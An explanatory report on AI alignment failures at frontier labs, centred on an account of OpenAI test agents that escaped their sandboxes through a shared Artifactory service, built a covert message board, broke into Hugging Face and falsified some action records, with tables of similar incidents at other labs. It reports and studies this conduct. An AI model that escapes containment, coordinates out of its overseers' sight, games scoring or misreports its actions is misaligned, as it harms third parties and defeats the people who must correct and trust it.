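# When a major AI alignment failure might occur at a frontier lab, and whether it would change industry practice

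## What counts as a major alignment failure

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes intended goals and values in its definition, with the emphasis at present on behaviour. An alignment failure is harm or unauthorised action that arises from what an AI system itself pursues, rather than from a user's malice or an ordinary malfunction. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Researchers have long argued about when a major alignment failure is likely at such a lab and whether it would change how the industry works.

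In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the software platform Hugging Face. The incident is a partial answer to the question of when a major alignment failure might occur. How complete an answer it is depends on how one defines an alignment failure and how severe a failure must be to count as major.

### The technology in brief

An AI model is a computer program that processes inputs to generate outputs, and it usually learns to do this from data. A chatbot answers a question and then waits, whereas an agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. The *Singapore Consensus* definition adds that agents make plans, adapt when outcomes are uncertain and may delegate tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight. If a chatbot proposes a destructive command, a person has to run it, but an agent can run the command itself. Developers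 therefore often test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems.

Much of an agent's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives a numerical score, and becomes more likely to repeat high-scoring actions. The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. Where the two differ, the result can be reward hacking, which *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) describes as getting a high score without doing what people wanted. A commenter on Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) gives a common example, a simulated racing boat that scored best by collecting power-ups and never completed the race properly. Similarly, an agent that a programmer asks to make a failing test pass might rewrite the test instead of fixing the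 code.

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they act. Chain-of-thought monitoring uses automated systems to read that text and flag misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes a system that reviews an agent's actions as well as its reasoning and can stop a conversation. The system runs asynchronously, so an agent may finish an action before the system reviews it. OpenAI also warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

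### Telling alignment failure from its neighbours

Suppose a delivery firm uses an agent to plan its routes. If the manager tells the agent to reduce delays, and it breaks into the city's traffic computer and turns the lights green for the firm's vans, that is an alignment failure, because nobody asked for the intrusion, nothing broke, and it served the result the agent was working towards. If instead an employee orders the agent to list customers who are away from home, and sells the list to burglars, that is misuse. If the agent reads 3/4 as 3 April when the customer meant 4 March, and insulin arrives a month late, that is an ordinary malfunction. If the firm leaves the agent's password on a public web page and a thief uses it to copy customer records, the fault is weak security.

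An agent "pursues" a result if its steps keep serving that result as obstacles appear and circumstances change. The word describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the agent has feelings or is conscious.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind draw nearly the same lines in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They separate misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (harms from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, which no change to a single one of them would have prevented). They define misalignment as the AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. Their example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. They read "knowingly" very broadly, to include harm from a bias the model picked up in training, harm from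 a model that learned in training to treat the harmful action as good, and harm that the model makes no attempt to hide.

Other sources classify failures differently, which affects comparisons of their counts. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI applies "misalignment" to any behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. By that definition, a model that hides a small error from its user qualifies even if no harm follows. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside ordinary unreliability.

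Real events can also fall into more than one category. To leave its sandbox, an agent needs both a security flaw and a tendency to exploit it. Fixing the flaw solves the security problem but doesn't remove the tendency.

### Four levels of severity

The scale below is this reference's own. The examples are invented.

| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seen only in a test | In a simulated company, an agent sends secret files to a fictional rival |
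| 2 | Unauthorised action on real systems with limited harm | An agent breaks into another firm's server to finish a task sooner, and the firm recovers within days |
| 3 | Mass harm: at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | An agent at a chemical plant switches off alarms to meet an output target, and an explosion kills 60 people |
| 4 | Loss of control that people cannot reverse | Copies of a model run so much computing and infrastructure that nobody can shut them down |

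Level 2 covers incidents as different in severity as a stray file upload and a break-in that costs $300 million, because the scale has no intermediate level.

The level 3 line adapts the definition of "catastrophic risk" in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a law on frontier AI developers that the state enacted in September 2025. Under *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's copy, the term covers any foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident in which more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or in which property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. The model must also have done one of three things:

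- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Level 3 is narrower than the statute in two respects. First, an explosion that seriously injured 51 people but killed none would meet the statute's casualty threshold but would not reach level 3 unless the damage reached $1 billion. Second, the statute's weapons clause covers misuse, where the bad intent comes from a person, so an event can satisfy the statute without being an alignment failure.

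The threshold of 50 people is arbitrary. An earlier California State Assembly analysis of the bill put it at more than 100 people, and a later one put it at more than 50. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its financial threshold is at least a hundred times higher than California's. Two forecasters who both give a date for an AI "catastrophe" may therefore be forecasting quite different events.

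Level 4, where regaining control is impossible, is harder to pin down because no one can say in advance when that point is reached. It is narrower than the loss of control Bengio and colleagues describe, which also includes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on Christiano's essay, asked whether an irrecoverable failure would require AI control over militaries or over basic infrastructure, and complained that the essay did not settle it. In the same discussion, Christiano placed the decisive moment before any visible seizure of power, perhaps by about a year. If he is right, people could pass level 4 without noticing and date it only in hindsight, if anyone is still able to.

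### Why the first failure has no single date

Forecasting when the first major alignment failure will happen requires specifying how severe the event must be, how large a part misalignment must play in causing it, and whether the public must learn of it. If any of these conditions is made stricter, the first qualifying event cannot come earlier, because every event that meets the stricter condition also meets the looser one. For example, the first event at level 3 or worse cannot come before the first at level 2 or worse.

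The date of the first major alignment failure depends most on how severe a failure must be to count as major. Developers have seen level 1 failures for years. Level 2 failures had begun by October 2025, based on a case reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI was testing whether a model could cite publicly available data. When the model could not find what it needed, it uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and then tried to cite that file as its source. Although this was a test, the hosting service was real, and nobody had told the model to use it. The incident was arguably trivial, but it clearly meets level 2, and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 leaves no doubt that level 2 failures have occurred. When level 3 and 4 failures might occur remains an open question.

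When an event has several causes, whether it counts as a major alignment failure depends on how much misalignment must have contributed. SB 53 requires only that a model "materially contribute" to the harm. A stricter rule would require misalignment to be the main cause, and a company could then argue that almost any escape was mainly a security lapse, since a better sandbox would have stopped it. The contributory test is easier to apply and gives earlier predicted dates for a major failure. Forecasters seldom say which test they are using, though the choice could shift the predicted date by years.

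Even when nobody disputes the facts, the date of a failure can depend on whether it is counted from the act or from its disclosure. OpenAI disclosed the October 2025 upload on 16 September 2026, eleven months later, as one of six cases released with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company described the six as behaviour it had observed in the last six months. It may have discovered the October case late, or the wording may just be loose. If the discovery was late, the act, the discovery and the disclosure each have a different date.

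Some incidents become public only because outsiders find them. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI officials knew the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026, but chose not to disclose it until Reuters reported it in September. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the activity because it did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the incident also did not fit cleanly into the existing reporting categories of security breach and serious harm. The date of the first public failure therefore depends partly on disclosure policy and journalism.

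A resolvable version of the question is, "In what year will the public first learn of an alignment failure at a frontier lab that was level 3 or above and to which misalignment materially contributed?"

### Three borderline cases

Suppose a hospital tells an agent to cut its data-storage bill by 40 per cent before Friday. The agent follows the instruction too literally and deletes the backups, which take up the most space. On Saturday a disk fails and the hospital loses a week of patient records. Under Shah and colleagues' approach, the classification depends on the information the model had. The deletion is misalignment if the agent's written reasoning noted that the hospital would want to keep the backups, and a mistake if the agent took them for duplicates. OpenAI's broader definition, as Gulf News gives it, would probably cover both cases. The narrower definition seems better, because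 the broad one counts every misunderstanding by a capable agent as an alignment failure, which makes the category uninformative. However, written reasoning is imperfect evidence, and without it investigators might never determine which case occurred. If the only harm is the lost records, the severity is level 2.

In the second case, a criminal orders an agent to steal payment data from one retailer. The agent does so, then attacks the retailer's bank and forty of the bank's other clients, none of which the criminal had mentioned. The damage comes to $1.4 billion, of which the retailer bears $50 million. The theft from the retailer is misuse, but no one told the agent to attack the others. Shah and colleagues expect cases that combine misuse and misalignment, though their example starts with the AI. In it, a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights, the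 numerical parameters that make up a model, out of the company. Under the contributory test, the criminal's case is a level 3 alignment failure. Under the main-cause test, people could defend either answer, because none of the damage would have happened without the criminal's order, but about 96 per cent of it came from attacks the criminal hadn't ordered.

The third involves a rogue deployment, which means copies of a model running inside or outside a company without its knowledge or control. During training, an agent copies its weights to a rented server, where the copy runs for three weeks. Staff find it, delete it, spend $2 million on the clean-up and tell nobody. If they found every copy, the event is level 2, because people lost control and then regained it. An outsider using public records to date the first rogue deployment would miss this one.

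### Warning shots

People discussing whether a failure would change the industry usually use the term "warning shot" for a failure short of catastrophe that leads people to take a larger risk more seriously. *What is a "warning shot"?*, an entry on the educational site AISafety.info, links the term to existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or its prospects. Its example is an AI system of human-level intelligence that tries to take over a data centre and is stopped before it does significant harm.

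AISafety.info credits Christiano's March 2019 essay with the first use of the term in the AI safety literature. The essay does use the term, but the site gives no evidence that it was the first to do so. The phrase is an old military one, so others may well have used it earlier.

People also disagree about how bad an event must be to count as a warning shot. AISafety.info describes a broad sense that includes any AI-caused event that inspires concern, even an escape attempt that does no harm. The narrow sense includes only disasters such as mass death. The broad sense starts at level 1 of the four-level scale and the narrow sense at about level 3, so people can disagree about whether warning shots have been happening for years or the first is still to come.

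The usual definition of a warning shot includes both an event and the reaction it provokes. This makes "warning shots change behaviour" close to true by definition, a circularity that the essayist Gwern Branwen has objected to. AISafety.info's historical examples don't apply the definition consistently. The site counts the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant because it changed American opinion on nuclear risk. But its case for COVID-19 as a warning about biological risk is mainly that the pandemic exposed weaknesses in the global response, which is true whether or not governments then fixed them.

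It is better to classify a failure by its level and cause first, then assess separately whether people became more worried and whether they acted differently. A level 2 break-in is still a level 2 failure if everyone ignores it. If a level 1 test result frightens a legislature into passing a law, it is a warning shot in the broad sense, even though it hurt nobody.

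## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the machines that run its live service. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to do this, and OpenAI did not realise what had happened until a week after the attack ended.

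No other alignment failure is documented in such detail. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside inquiry the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

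### The test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must use that particular vulnerability to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the test with its usual cyber safeguards off to find out the most the models could do.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

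Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no intended contact with the other agents. However, they could all fetch software packages through the same internal copy of Artifactory, a storage tool made by JFrog. The agents used Artifactory to communicate with each other and to get out of their sandboxes.

### Eight weeks of warnings

The behaviour first appeared in training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that its sandbox could not reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory. On 12 May another agent needed a protein database file it didn't have. It wrote in its reasoning that other agents might have the file, so it left a note on Artifactory asking them to upload it. OpenAI counts this as the first message. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own,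 and the notes grew into a message board. None of this required a security flaw, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared login.

By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with information from the board. Around the same time an internal OpenAI team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board, but the runs continued.

On 26 June agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. Staff then discovered the break-in, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the system, which OpenAI says also cleared the message board as a side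 effect. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the board's significance at the time. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

The repair held for less than two days. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and later that day they had a new message board.

### The intrusion

Wijk and colleagues found that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the board. Those that joined divided up the work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. It also had some agents recruit volunteers that were near the end of their running time for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own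 tasks but might help the other agents.

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July the same agent extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server, including credentials for the production systems. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects and joined in. That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator access to several clusters of machines.

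The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle its datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, databases and internal messaging. They staged parts of the attack from a customer's application on the cloud service Modal and a user's account at another company.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so it can't have stopped the agents in response. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

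### Discovery and disclosure

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July in a blog post that described "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and some of them ran on a different internal model. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its break-in, which suggested that both companies were dealing with the same incident. OpenAI announced its agents' role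 on 21 July.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. People at OpenAI had seen the agents' unauthorised messages in May and again in June. An attack on OpenAI's own systems, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, finally led the company to make the connection.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face began as a search for information about how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they inferred from it that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by a forbidden route. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they already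 had. Early press accounts said instead that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for solutions online.

The evidence suggests what the agents' motives were, but it is rough. An AI classifier labelled 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and judged that about 60 per cent mainly wanted information about the scorer and about 30 per cent mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they found the two motives hard to tell apart. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a later edit to one public account softened its language about an answer key.

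Both motives amount to reward hacking, but the scorer motive is more troubling because it led agents to try to deceive whoever or whatever judged them. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents falsified the records of some of their actions, always in small trials. Their reasoning about this concerned the automated scorer and almost never human reviewers.

Impossible tasks contributed a lot to this. No OpenAI model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, yet those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. The share of impossible tasks should not exceed the share that no model has solved, so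 either one of the figures is wrong or they measure different things.

### The agents that held back

Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. One acknowledged this, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent took part. Some of the roughly 500 board members that never attacked had stopped running before the attack began, so not all of them had refused.

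Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that refused to take part at all, after it identified what it saw as malicious activity. Others set narrower limits. One kept using stolen credentials but, citing ethical risks, did not restart or delete Hugging Face machines, though it could have. Another asked the board whether it should email a real researcher for access to a dataset. A fellow agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and no email went out. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried. Some wrote that they had no way to do so, though they had not looked for one.

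Descriptions like these can make the agents sound like characters in a novel. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar objects to retellings in which agents are "giddy with excitement" and prefers the dry style of an accident report. His objection is fair, because the evidence shows only what the agents wrote and did, and words such as "declined" and "considered" should be read as descriptions of that.

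### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI calls the event misaligned behaviour in an outlier scenario, and attributes it to a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. It traces the behaviour to training. When staff reviewed old training runs, they found that models had earned reward for cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time on a site with no function for doing so. It gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and was also rewarded.

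OpenAI also found that out-of-bounds probing of the environment became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but more serious ones, such as those sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this messaging began as a side effect of training models to collaborate through an official tool. The explanation is plausible and fits the trends, but it is unproven because OpenAI does not report training a comparison model without the flawed tasks.

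The models' persistence made things worse. They rarely gave up on a task, and they were more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. The scoring presumably added to the pressure, because an agent succeeded only by submitting the right flag. An agent that honestly reported that a task was impossible would have scored no better than one that failed.

OpenAI also lacked suitable monitoring. It had mainly used chain-of-thought monitoring on its internal coding agents, and had not extended it to research tests like this one. The company estimates that its current system, which it expanded after the attack, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but no outsider has confirmed this. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and they let the test go on after one reached them on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. OpenAI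 has since told staff to pause any activity that they cannot clear within 30 minutes of a severe alert, a rule that may matter more than the monitor itself.

### Alignment failure or containment failure?

Commentators disagree about whether the fault lay with the models or with the setup they ran in. Haldar calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and there is a good case for that view. OpenAI told the models to attack software, switched off the safeguards, set tasks that nobody could complete and connected all the sandboxes to one vulnerable service. Staff then saw the warning signs and carried on. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues that nobody can list everything a frontier model might try, so security teams should control what it can do rather than rely on predicting its behaviour.

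OpenAI's later experiments lend some support to this side by showing that the unusual set-up mattered a great deal. When the company ran ExploitGym with the system prompt and software that its customers' agents use, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

Those who see an alignment failure can point out that the instructions clearly specified the one vulnerability each agent could use, and that the agents recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits. The behaviour also did not originate in the hacking test. A critique in OODA Loop's *What Happened* stresses that models built the first message board during training, when they did not have the excuse of a cyber test. Security improvements also lagged behind the agents, which found a new route to the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. OpenAI accepted from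 the start that the break-in was both an alignment failure and a security failure. Its first statement, quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, called for stronger alignment as well as stronger cyber protections.

Both faults were necessary for the break-in, so there is little point in arguing over which was the real cause. It counts as an alignment failure because the agents carried out the attack to get a passing score. It also meets Shah and colleagues' requirement that the system act knowingly, at least in the many cases where agents wrote that the attack was out of scope.

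The disagreement matters more for predictions. If weak containment is the main problem, such failures should become rarer as companies build better sandboxes. If the models' tendencies are the main problem, they will also show up in ordinary work, where agents have legitimate access to real systems outside a sandbox. The training evidence suggests the tendency is real and can arise without a hacking test, but the hundredfold drop suggests ordinary instructions suppress much of it.

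ndurner, in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, takes a middle position. The newsletter cites another commentator, Bradley, who expects developers to patch each new form of reward hacking, as they did when models cheated on coding tests. ndurner accepts that the models stayed corrigible this time, meaning that they did not resist human correction, but warns that a less corrigible successor could hide behind the same kind of test-gaming. This worry seems reasonable. If developers come to regard cheating on tests as a routine bug, they may miss a case in which the model has a further aim.

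### How severe it was

The break-in was a level 2 failure. Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators report any deaths, and OpenAI found no impact on its own customers' data. OpenAI gives no estimate of the total cost. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. That request doesn't measure the damage, but even that sum is only a tenth of the level 3 threshold.

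The break-in was not level 4 either, because people regained control. It also does not fit the definition of a rogue deployment very well, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself, although for days it did not know what they were doing.

Still, the harm was limited partly because the agents were trying to get a passing score on a test, and destroying things would not have helped. They had enough access to change Hugging Face's computing infrastructure, and at least one could have deleted running machines. Agents with the same access and a different goal could have done far more damage.

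### Limits of the evidence

The outside inquiry covered only part of the incident. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They and the company agreed on seven questions, which limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. They did not examine the first messages in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the origins of the behaviour in training or the quality of OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI's account of the causes has therefore not been independently checked. The investigators did not see the company's report before publication.

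Their findings also depended heavily on how much data OpenAI gave them. On their second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which turned out to cover around 30 per cent of the relevant activity. On the third they had about 1,300, covering over 90 per cent, and learned for the first time that agents had successfully falsified some records.

There was too much text for anyone to read in the time available, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of the analysis. It made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also could not run the main research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

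The terms gave OpenAI considerable influence over what the public could read. It could redact any non-public information and allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The investigators say they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

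The inquiry supplied much of what outsiders had been demanding. One question in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) was how the system had rationalised its behaviour, and the published excerpts largely answer it. But OpenAI invited the investigators, limited the period of the inquiry and controlled the redactions, so the findings are much better evidence of what the agents did than of whether the company was negligent.

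A complete investigation would still describe only one case. The 700 attackers ran on two models and read the same message board, so they are closer to a single observation than to 700 independent ones. The main model was also unusually persistent and ran without the safeguards that customers' agents have. The public learned of the attack because the victim, another company, noticed it and disclosed it. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own systems, the event might have stayed private, as the takeover of the German wiki did until Reuters reported it.

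## Incident records and the rate they imply

Two days after OpenAI announced its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began reviewing the records of its own cyber tests, and within another day it had found three break-ins. More cases from several companies became public during the autumn. There are now enough cases to estimate how often alignment failures happen, though the estimate is much more reliable for small failures than for large ones.

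### The known cases

Most of what the public knows comes from the companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July. Anthropic's longer assessment, published on 9 September, added a fourth break-in, and its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder cases on 9 October. Press reports fill some gaps. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) also covers an Australian case, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions a case at Meta.

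| Date of action | Date of disclosure | Company | What happened | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 and May 2026 | 9 October 2026 | Anthropic | A test model submitted 20 visa applications on the US State Department's live website | 2 |
| January 2026 | 9 September 2026 | Anthropic | An early Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, failed, then broke into outside systems and read a user's personal information | 2 |
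| Between April and July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target | 2 |
| Between April and July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | 2 |
| Between April and July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic | An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | 2 |
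| By September 2026 | September 2026 | OpenAI | An agent hacked an Australian health data portal | 2 |
| By September 2026 | By September 2026 | Meta | A model hacked a real company during a safety test | 2 |
| 18 July 2026 | 9 October 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide | 2 |
| By October 2026 | 9 October 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university's server to run its own commands | 2 |
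| 20 September 2026 | By 18 November 2026 | OpenAI | A model in training got past network isolation and reached the internet | 2 |
| 17 October 2026 | 18 November 2026 | OpenAI | An agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an outside address, but never ran them | 1 |

Anthropic's four break-ins all happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by one outside company, Irregular. As in ExploitGym, the model had to retrieve a flag, in this case from a fictional target. The prompts told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so these models, unlike OpenAI's agents, did not have to break out of anything.

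Claude Mythos 5 made the most extensive effort. It found setup instructions that named a package missing from PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so anyone following them would install whatever it published under that name. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, and a phone number to get the email address. The model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, failed, and eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. The package stayed online for about an hour. One of the 15 systems that ran it belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

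In July, Anthropic called these events closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, saying the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. For the September assessment, researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justify continuing the task. Leaving these cases out of a count of alignment failures would have been reasonable in August but not in late September. The later assessment is better supported, because the first relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

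The October cases are harder to classify. Anthropic's report does not name the agencies involved. The visa figures come from the State Department, whose spokesman said that all the applications were incomplete and that the department had processed none of them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of the applications to August 2025. Anthropic describes a model that was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form but submitted the real one. Either the copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

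The police tip came from a test in which Haiku 4.5 worked through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it wrote that it remembered seeing someone matching the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions barred it from logging in to sites but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and did not intend to deceive anyone. If so, the tip was a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense, and some of the visa applications may have been too. The university case is a clearer alignment failure. Mythos Preview hit an error in a public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server's code and exploited it to finish its calculations.

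If any of the visa applications from August 2025 was an alignment failure, the earliest known level 2 case came two months before OpenAI's stray file upload of October 2025.

OpenAI's two autumn cases came from training runs. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The email case began with a request for a document about health and fitness priorities. To save space, the agent's software replaced the conversation so far with an accurate summary. KIberblick's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026) recounts that the agent still started looking for a vehicle-cost script that nobody had mentioned, and then wrote the email scripts. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training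 models to resist prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text that an agent reads), but Hindustan Times quotes the company as uncertain.

Other cases are public only in outline. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports 53 cases in which OpenAI's agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms, and one in which an agent published a secret access key in pieces to get past security controls. OpenAI has also disclosed unplanned activity by its agents on the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

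### What the collections count

Several organisations keep a tally of such events. METR compiled one for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, and maintains it online as *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes one kept by the cybersecurity company Manifold Security, and Mawson cites the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database. The broadest is the AI Incident Database, and the fastest-growing is a tracker run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation. California has produced its own count for a lawsuit against OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

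| Collection | Total | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Agentic Incidents Database | 30 | 2022 to October 2026 | File deletions, intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls by autonomous agents |
| METR | 44 | Collected for a report on February to March 2026 | Agents taking steps clearly against the user's intention |
| Manifold Security | 59 | July 2025 to September 2026 | Publicly reported harmful actions that the agent's operator did not intend |
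| State of California | 80 | | Alleged "loss of control" at OpenAI alone |
| AI Incident Database | Over 1,000 | Ongoing | Harms involving AI of any kind, including deliberate misuse |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 11.3 a day | 30 days to 7 August 2026 | Reported loss-of-control incidents |

Much of the spread in these rates comes from differences in what each source counts as an incident. The AI Incident Database includes misuse by people, such as a Russian disinformation network that flooded the internet with falsehoods for chatbots to repeat. METR excludes misuse and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, but includes 18 incidents from its own capability tests, which are level 1 on the four-level scale. Manifold's definition covers ordinary malfunctions as well as alignment failures, and outsiders often can't tell the two apart because companies fully disclosed the root cause in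 only 24 per cent of its 59 cases.

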